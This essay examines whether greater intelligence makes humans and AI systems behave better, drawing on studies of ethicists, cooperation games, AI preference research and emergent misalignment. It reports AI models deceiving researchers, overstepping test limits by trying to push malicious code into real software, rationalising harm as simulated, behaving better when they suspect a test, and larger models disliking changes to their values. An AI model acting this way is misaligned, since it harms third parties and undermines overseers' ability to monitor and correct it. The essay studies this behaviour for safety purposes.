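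Intelligence might improve people's behaviour mainly when they apply it to ethics. Professional ethicists do this for a living, and if Socrates was right that nobody knowingly does wrong, they should behave unusually well. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) compared them with other academics on 18 measures. For some direct measures, the researchers sent professors emails that seemed to come from students and counted the cups that audiences left behind at philosophy conferences. Other measures relied on what professors said about themselves, as does every row of this table except the first.

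| Behaviour | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replied to the email | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| Ate the meat of a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Had agreed to donate their organs | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Had given blood in the current or previous year | 13% | 14% | 10% |
| Had given at least 3% of the year's income to charity | 66% | 42% | 63% |

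Ethicists reported giving more to charity than other philosophers did, but not clearly more than other professors. They came out worse in a comparison of library books. Among books that were off the shelves, 8.5% of those on ethics were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7% of other philosophy books, though the borrowers may not have been ethicists. When Schwitzgebel and Rust combined 17 of the measures with equal weight, ethicists had broken the relevant norm 30.1% of the time and other philosophers 31.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

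Ethicists seem to hold stricter moral opinions. Sixty per cent of them thought it was morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45% of other philosophers and only 19% of other professors. Ethicists were also somewhat more likely to say they never ate it, but those who did ate it often enough that ethicists overall were no more likely than other philosophers to have gone without it on a typical evening. Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019) describes a similar survey of 417 German-speaking professors, which Schwitzgebel counts as further evidence that ethicists behave no better.

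These comparisons are between professors, so they test expertise more than intelligence. They also don't show how ethicists would have behaved if they had studied something else. Perhaps people who find it hard to be good are more drawn to ethics.

Schwitzgebel later tested whether teaching ethics could change students' behavior, and expected to find no detectable effect. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, he, Cokelet and Singer divided 1,332 university students between a class on eating meat and a class on giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch a video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes. The researchers then examined campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% after the class on meat and stayed at 52% after the class on charity.

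In the earlier experiment, assignment to groups was only partly random, and vegetarians led all the discussions of meat. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the experiment with teachers who had a variety of diets, and showed a film about factory farms to only half the groups. Meat fell from 30% to 21% of purchases among students who were in the film groups and from 30% to 25% among those in the other groups, while the purchases of students who took no class on meat ethics hardly changed. The film made no detectable difference to students' opinions. The researchers could trace the purchases of only 113 students from the classes, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

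Good arguments can therefore change what people do, at least for a while. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe a study at Occidental College in which a talk on climate change and health lowered the share of meals with meat from about 58% to 54%. By the end of the academic year, the share had returned to roughly its earlier level. If the effects of an ethics class fade in the same way, that could help explain why students respond to an argument that many ethicists accept but don't follow. The class probably also relied on the students' existing dislike of animal suffering.

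### Haber, Einstein and the Wannsee conference

Averages leave room for extreme cases, and Armstrong uses a list of scientists to argue that highly intelligent people can have very different motives. Fritz Haber and Albert Einstein, friends who both worked in Berlin during the First World War, are an example. Haber, a chemist, had discovered how to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, which led to the fertilisers that now help to feed billions of people. In 1915 he supervised the release of chlorine gas against Allied soldiers at Ypres, while Einstein opposed the war from the start.

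In January 1942, fifteen senior German officials met in a villa beside the Wannsee, a lake in Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. Eight had doctorates. A doctorate doesn't measure intelligence directly, but after the war the psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave intelligence tests to the Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg, and nearly all scored above average. Hermann Göring scored 138, on a scale where the average is 100.

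These cases show that intelligence and education don't guarantee decency, but we can't tell from them how often clever people are cruel. The officials came to Wannsee because of their posts, and the German civil service recruited many of its senior staff from law graduates. A meeting of the same ministries on a routine subject, such as railway timetables, might have included just as many people with doctorates. To learn whether educated people were more or less likely to take part in the murders, we would have to compare them with less educated Germans who had the same opportunity.

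The Wannsee conference also shows a limit of the research on crime. The officials were carrying out state policy, and no German court at the time would have convicted them for it. A study that relied on convictions could have counted them as law-abiding.

### Would the same be true of other minds?

If every child in a country had French lessons from the age of five, the cleverest would probably speak the best French, but an equally clever child elsewhere wouldn't necessarily speak French without lessons. Most people likewise grow up with parents who tell them off for hurting others and playmates who hit back, and most have some natural sympathy to build on. Intelligence may help people learn from all this without being a substitute for it.

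Upbringing matters even among humans. Dawson's *What Childhood Leaves Behind* examined how much 24,140 adults in the United Kingdom trusted other people. Those with higher cognitive ability were more trusting, but PsyPost's *Intelligence makes people more trusting, but early hardship cuts this benefit* reports that the effect was only about half as strong among people who had grown up with disadvantages. The University of Bath's *Childhood disadvantage can limit the social benefits of intelligence later in life* adds that the link is much weaker in lower-income countries. One explanation is that people in harsh surroundings have fewer chances to learn that trusting others benefits them. Trusting others isn't the same as treating them well, but if a difficult childhood can halve a link between intelligence and social attitudes, the link might be absent in a mind that never had a childhood.

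People with psychopathic personalities tend to lack sympathy, so they may be a closer parallel to a machine that doesn't care about us. Frisell and colleagues mention clinical studies suggesting that higher intelligence may go with more violence in this group. That evidence is tentative, but it fits the idea that intelligence helps people act on whatever motives they have.

The findings on cooperation seem more likely to apply to machines, because they depend on foresight rather than sympathy. But, as with Kant's devils, foresight restrains a selfish mind only while others can punish it. Suppose one player in Proto's game had to cooperate whatever the other did. The other player could earn 50 points a round by defecting instead of 48 by cooperating, which would cut the first player's points from 48 to 12. A perfectly farsighted player who cared only about his own points would defect every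 round.

As Heylighen argues, AI systems that learn from human writing get something like a human upbringing. Finding out whether they behave better as they become more capable therefore requires testing the systems themselves.

### What people expect of a clever machine

Many people expect a more intelligent machine to be morally better. *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies with 3,895 people, mostly in Britain. Myers and Everett preregistered all nine, recording their plans before collecting the data.

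In four pilot studies that asked only about AI, people expected a more intelligent AI to be more moral. In the first, participants read experts' optimistic or pessimistic predictions about how intelligent AI would become, and in the second they read about a particular AI with high or low intelligence. In the other two, they rated an AI, then learned that a breakthrough had made it much more intelligent or much more moral, and rated it again.

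The five main studies compared an AI called OmegaAI with a man called Tom. In the first, 695 participants read that experts had rated Tom or OmegaAI as extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. Participants judged both Tom and OmegaAI to be more moral when described as highly intelligent. In the next study, participants read about a breakthrough that raised Tom or OmegaAI from very low intelligence to a superhuman level. On a seven-point scale, Tom's morality ratings rose by about 0.2 points, while OmegaAI's rose by about 1.1.

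Participants might have meant only that a more intelligent machine would understand morality better, which is a reasonable thing to expect. Myers and Everett therefore asked separately about moral competence, such as the ability to predict whether an action will turn out badly, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help people and avoid harming them. They also told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve whatever goal Tom or OmegaAI was working towards. This is very close to Bostrom's definition. One study found higher ratings of both competence and motivation for agents with high intelligence. Another asked for ratings before and after an increase in intelligence, with these approximate changes on the seven-point scale:

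| Rating | Change for Tom | Change for OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Danger | +0.5 | −0.4 |

The change in Tom's trustworthiness could be chance, and the evidence that OmegaAI seemed less dangerous is weak. In the last study, 365 participants said directly how much they thought the increase in intelligence would change each quality. They expected both Tom and OmegaAI to become more competent, better motivated, more trustworthy and more dangerous. The results about danger were inconsistent across the nine studies. People may see that a more intelligent machine could do more harm but also think it would be less likely to want to.

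These findings come from short descriptions of an imaginary man and machine, and people might judge a real system differently after using it. Participants may also have assumed that developers would make their AI behave well, although the descriptions of the breakthrough mentioned only its intelligence. Nor do people always expect greater intelligence to make someone more moral. Myers and Everett cite an earlier study in which people thought that humans who had used brain technology to gain superhuman intelligence were less moral.

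People who infer that a more intelligent AI is also more moral may often be right about today's systems, but for the wrong reason. Myers and Everett argue that more capable systems tend to match human moral judgements largely because developers work hard to train them to. They worry that people who think greater intelligence is enough to make a machine safe will see less need for that work.

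## Do AI systems behave better as they become more capable?

New AI models often behave better than the ones they replace, but we can't conclude that greater intelligence is the reason, because companies usually give a new model more training in good behaviour when they make it more capable. Similarly, if a school improved its maths lessons and its moral education in the same year, and its next pupils were cleverer and kinder, we couldn't tell whether being cleverer had made them kinder.

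Companies train large language models in two main stages. The model first learns to predict an enormous amount of text, and then the company rewards the kinds of answers and actions it wants. Anthropic, for example, has written a long description of the values and character it wants its model Claude to have. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), this document directly shapes Claude's behavior, though Claude may not always live up to it.

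Suppose an old model does something harmful in 20% of tests and its more capable successor does so in 5%. To learn why the rate fell, researchers would need to test two more models, which companies have little reason to build.

| | Older training in good behaviour | Newer training in good behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable model | 20% | ? |
| More capable model | ? | 5% |

If the missing figure in the bottom row were 30%, greater capability would have made behaviour worse, and the new training would have more than offset that. If it were 8%, greater capability would account for most of the improvement. Capability might also make the training work better, because a more capable model can learn more from the same examples. Both missing figures could then be close to 20%, and only the combination would bring the rate down.

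Even training meant only to improve a system's ability can change what it pursues. A program rewarded only for winning a long video game such as Minecraft usually fails to learn, because it never wins by luck and so never earns the reward. It does much better if engineers also reward it for exploring and gathering resources. But it may then pursue resources for their own sake, even though the engineers wanted them only as a step towards winning.

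Nobody has made the full set of comparisons for the best current models. Researchers have instead compared models of different sizes, made one model think for longer, and changed a model's values while leaving most of its abilities unchanged.

### How preferences change with scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the preferences of 23 language models with very different abilities. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly showed each model two of these and asked which it preferred, swapping the order so that a habit of answering "A" wouldn't be mistaken for a preference.

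They then looked for scores that would explain the choices. In their model, each outcome $x$ has an average score $m_x$ and a spread $d_x$, which allows for some inconsistency. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is:

$$\Pr(\text{choose } x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{d_x^2 + d_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the bell-curve function from the Swedish study of violent crime. For example, if two outcomes' scores differ by 1 and each has a spread of 0.5, a model should pick the higher-scoring outcome about 92% of the time. The more accurately such scores predict choices that the researchers held back, the more coherent the model's preferences are.

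Models that did better on a broad multiple-choice exam had more coherent preferences. They were less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed such a circle. Larger models also more consistently gave a situation a higher score if it was likely to lead to an outcome they liked. When they could answer freely, for instance about which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

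This fits the part of the obliqueness thesis that says chaotic values are hard to combine with great intelligence. The models' preferences also grew more alike, but Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models learned from much the same text. If so, the agreement is weak evidence for the bolder diagonality thesis. The evidence would be stronger if a model trained only on the pebble-sorters' books came to agree with one trained on ours.

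The models' choices about delayed money suggest that they were copying people rather than reasoning their way to better values. Mazeika and colleagues offered them $1,000 now or a different sum some months later. Someone who discounts future money by the same percentage for each month of delay will choose consistently over time. People tend to value money $n$ months away roughly in proportion to $1/(1 + kn)$, where $k$ measures impatience. They may prefer $1,000 today to $1,100 next month, yet prefer $1,100 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve. A year later, they would want to reverse that second choice. Among models whose answers formed a clear pattern, the larger ones fitted this human curve better and the constant-percentage curve worse.

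Some of the preferences that emerged were reassuring. Larger models were generally more averse to outcomes in which an AI gained power by force, although a few capable models were not. Models moderately liked other kinds of power, with no trend by size.

Other preferences were alarming. OpenAI's GPT-4o seemed to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The model may deny valuing one nationality above another if asked directly.

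Mazeika and colleagues inferred these trades from many separate choices by fitting a curve, $U(N) = a \ln N + b$, for the value of saving $N$ lives. On that curve, saving 100 people instead of 10 adds only as much value as saving 10 instead of one. The curve fits well, but few people would endorse it as a moral principle. The model's answers also had no real consequences, and the trades may partly reflect how models handle strange questions about large numbers.

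Larger models were also more opposed to changes in their own values. The researchers described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and larger models tended to dislike these futures more when the original preference was strong. The argument for goal preservation predicts this, but Mazeika and colleagues caution that the finding doesn't show models actively resisting change.

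The 23 models differed in training as well as size, so the study doesn't show which of these led the larger ones to oppose coercion.

### Thinking more and sharing less

To see what thinking does to a model's conduct, Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used games that economists had designed for people. In the main one, each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a common pot. The experimenters double the pot and share it equally among all four. If $k$ of the other three players contribute, a player earns:

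$$\text{keep: } 100 + 50k, \qquad \text{contribute: } 50 + 50k$$

A player always earns 50 more points by keeping their points than by contributing them. But each player ends up with 200 points if everyone contributes, and 100 if everyone keeps them.

Li and Shirado compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. They also had the models play a prisoner's dilemma and a game in which a player with 100 points decides how many to give to a partner who has none. Each cell shows the figure for a company's ordinary model, followed by the figure for its reasoning model.

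| Company | Contributed to the pot (of 100 trials) | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma (of 100 trials) | Average gift to the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 96, then 20 | 95, then 16 | 50%, then 42% |
| Google | 100, then 2 | 96, then 3 | 47%, then 30% |
| DeepSeek | 23, then 0 | 3, then 0 | 49%, then 28% |
| Anthropic | 99, then 93 | 100, then 96 | 41%, then 32% |

Companies train reasoning models differently from ordinary ones, so comparing these pairs doesn't isolate the effect of thinking. Li and Shirado isolated it better by testing GPT-4o alone and making it write out a set number of steps before deciding. It contributed 96% of the time when it answered in one step but only 33% of the time when it took fifteen. In a separate test, asking it to reflect on its first answer and choose again cut contributions by 58%. GPT-4o had the same training throughout, so something about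 the extra thinking must have caused the drop.

GPT-4o may have treated the game as an economics problem with a textbook answer, and followed that answer more closely the longer it worked. The instructions mentioned what each player would earn but not what a player should care about. In one trial, GPT-4o set itself five steps, the last of which was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". So the result doesn't mean that more thinking revealed underlying selfishness. But if intelligence by itself pushed minds towards regard for others, we would expect more thinking to produce at least some movement in that direction.

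In a single game, a selfish player does best by keeping the points. Over many rounds, a player who looks ahead can gain more by cooperating, as the high-scoring students did in Proto's experiment. Li and Shirado therefore had groups of four models play ten rounds, telling them only that future interactions were uncertain. Full cooperation would have added 4,000 points to a group's total. All-GPT-4o groups gained 3,932 on average, while groups using only o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, gained 740. The o1 groups contributed only about 20% of the time throughout the ten rounds.

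In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. As the rounds went on, GPT-4o contributed less and o1 somewhat more. In groups with two of each model, cooperation settled below 50%. A model can therefore earn more than its partners and still leave everyone, including itself, with less than a group of more cooperative models would earn.

Li and Shirado suggest that training with human feedback made the models generous by default, while the techniques for reasoning came partly from programs that play poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. This explanation is speculative and has to account for Anthropic's model, which hardly changed its decisions in two of the three games when it thought for longer, and for DeepSeek's ordinary model, which was not cooperative even though it answered without reasoning first. A model's conclusions after thinking seem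 to depend heavily on how its makers trained it.

These models all date from 2024 or early 2025 and are now far behind the best, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models would play. The design is worth repeating, because a researcher can make a model think longer without changing anything else about it.

### Changing values while abilities remain

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, changed a model's values without making it much more or less capable. They gave GPT-4o further training on about 6,000 programming tasks in which the user asked for ordinary help and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. Nothing in the tasks concerned ethics or politics.

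The retrained model then gave disturbing answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. These included harmful advice and claims that AIs should enslave humans. On questions the researchers had picked to reveal the change, it gave answers of this kind about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

A modest amount of training turned GPT-4o from a fairly well-behaved model into one that sometimes produced text wishing people harm, even though it kept most of its abilities. This supports the practical form of the orthogonality thesis and is hard to reconcile with the hope that a capable mind will notice a bad influence and reject it.

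But the result also supports Heylighen's view that a model's knowledge and values are tangled together. If values were as separate from everything else as the minus sign in the dam program, training on insecure code would have affected only the model's code. When Betley and colleagues had users in the training examples ask for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same flawed code, but the wider change didn't appear. The model seems to have picked up the apparent intention behind the code, which was deceitful in one case and helpful in the other.

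Training can also move values in a direction that more people would approve of. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to share the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a group meant to represent the public. The model's political bias fell, even in scenarios it hadn't been trained on.

### Knowing that an attack would hurt people

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well Anthropic's Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The model had internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally available models were off. In 9 of 43 attempts, it went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it used deception to try to get harmful code into software maintained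 by someone unconnected to the test. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations to find out why this had happened. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave bad arguments for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems, though less prominently.

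So Mythos 5 could give the right moral answer and still do the wrong thing. A motivational internalist might say it never sincerely judged the attack to be wrong, and Aristotle might compare it to his example of a drunk man reciting Empedocles. Either way, asking a model about ethics is a poor test of how it will behave when it has a task to finish.

The model doesn't seem to have wanted to hurt anyone. Like Bostrom's pi-calculator, it was pursuing something harmless in itself, and other people were in the way. These experiments don't show whether it considered the harm during the attack and set it aside, or didn't think of what it would have said if asked. Better thinking might fix the second problem. But Mythos 5 did think about whether its targets were real, and it came up with an excuse. People do this too, and those who reason well can often invent better excuses. Järviniemi and colleagues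 warn that such invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

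This is a second problem for anyone who wants to measure a trend, because more capable models are likely to be better at recognising tests. Let $s$ be the share of tests in which a model suspects that it is being tested. The rate of attacks that researchers observe is then:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = s \, r_{\text{suspicious}} + (1 - s)\, r_{\text{unsuspicious}}$$

Suppose two models both attack 2% of the time when they suspect a test and 20% of the time when they don't. If the older model suspects a test in 30% of tests and the newer one in 80%, researchers will observe attacks in 14.6% of tests of the older model and 5.6% of tests of the newer one. The newer model would look much safer, but in real use, both would attack 20% of the time if neither suspected a test.

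A model that suspects its situation isn't real may behave well because it thinks somebody is grading it, or badly because it thinks nobody will really get hurt. Mythos 5's excuses were of the second kind, so Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it believes the situation is a simulation.

### Unreleased models and rare failures

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. It reportedly tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*).

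One model can't establish a trend, but GPT-6.1 Astra is a clear case in which a company expected greater capability and got worse behaviour than it was willing to accept. It also shows how comparisons between released models can be biased. If companies hold back the models that behave worst, capability and good behaviour will appear to rise together among the released models, even if they don't do so overall.

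How often a model misbehaves is also an incomplete measure of the risk it poses. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* discusses Anthropic's assessment that Claude Mythos was both its best-aligned model so far and the one that posed the greatest alignment risk. Both could be true because the model rarely did anything reckless but was extremely capable when it did.

A more capable AI system can misbehave less often and still be more dangerous. For example, if an older model causes $1,000 of damage once in every thousand tasks and a newer one causes $100,000 of damage once in every ten thousand, the newer model misbehaves a tenth as often, but its average damage is $10 per task instead of $1. People will probably also trust a model with more important work once it has behaved well for a while, which would make its next failure more harmful.

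### Learning morality from human writing

On the optimistic reading, models learn human morality along with everything else. Training on millions of arguments, apologies, court judgments and novels teaches a model a great deal about what people consider cruel or unfair, and a more capable model will learn more. Developers can then explain what they want in ordinary language, which would have been useless with a chess program. They have to encourage conduct the model has already learned about, and don't need to define goodness mathematically.

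That is an advantage, and some of the evidence is consistent with it. GPT-4o usually gave half its points to a stranger, though nobody in the experiment had told it to be fair. The larger models' preference against coercion could come from the same source.

Still, human writing also teaches a model how people cheat, make excuses and talk themselves into things. Mythos 5 could recognise that its attacks would do harm, and GPT-4o kept its knowledge of what people think of slavery when Betley and colleagues retrained it. A model can use its knowledge of what people value to act on those values, but also to predict people, deceive them or tell them what they want to hear. How it uses that knowledge depends on what else its training has taught it to pursue.

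The optimist's most defensible claim is therefore that intelligence and human writing may make good conduct easier to teach, and that more capable models may need fewer examples to learn what their developers mean. The experiments above are compatible with this. But bad conduct may also become easier to teach, since a narrow set of lessons was enough to spoil GPT-4o's conduct.

### What OpenAI expects of capable models

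OpenAI plans to rely partly on its models' intelligence and partly on teaching. In October 2026, the company revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that as models become smarter and do more in the world, they need to understand human intentions and values well enough to "exercise good judgment" when their instructions don't cover a situation. The revised Spec is built around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimising harm, being honest, helping people make their own choices, and acting with care.

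OpenAI doesn't assume that a smart model will arrive at the values in its Model Spec by itself. The company writes the Spec, sets boundaries and trains models to respect them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The Chinese news report *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (凤凰网, 2026) says that current models don't yet fully meet the new standard and that OpenAI is looking for training methods that would make the principles part of how they behave.

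The Spec also limits how a model may use its judgement. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Spec's example of a user who is about to send an angry email and may regret it. The model can point this out and help the user think again, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. A model that decides for itself what people "really" want would take away their choices, as Reynolds planned to do to the whole world in Chiang's story. The Spec also requires models to support human oversight and accept correction and shutdown. These limits make sense if OpenAI thinks a model could be very intelligent and still be wrong about what is good for people.

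Under one new rule, a model must treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a test or a simulation. The rule addresses the kind of excuse Mythos 5 made. Mowshowitz asks why it covers only side effects, since a model can do just as much harm by succeeding at its main task.

He also regrets that OpenAI has dropped the sections in which it asked models to love humanity and be curious, which the company described as removing guidance on style. OpenAI may reasonably prefer rules whose results it can check, because nobody knows how to test a model for love. Newsroom America summarises care as paying attention to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. But a model could learn to do all of this without caring about anyone for their own sake, just as an accountant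 can do excellent work for clients he dislikes.

Researchers could test how much capability improves behavior by training models of several sizes on the same Spec, then giving them problems that the Spec doesn't mention. If the larger models handled these better, that would suggest that intelligence helps a model apply good values once it has them. A harder test would train a second set of models, safely contained, on a document that recommended indifference to other people. The orthogonality thesis leads us to expect that the larger models would learn this indifference at least as well as the smaller ones. If they resisted it more strongly instead, and their pretraining data didn't explain why, that would be some of the best evidence so far that intelligence corrects values.
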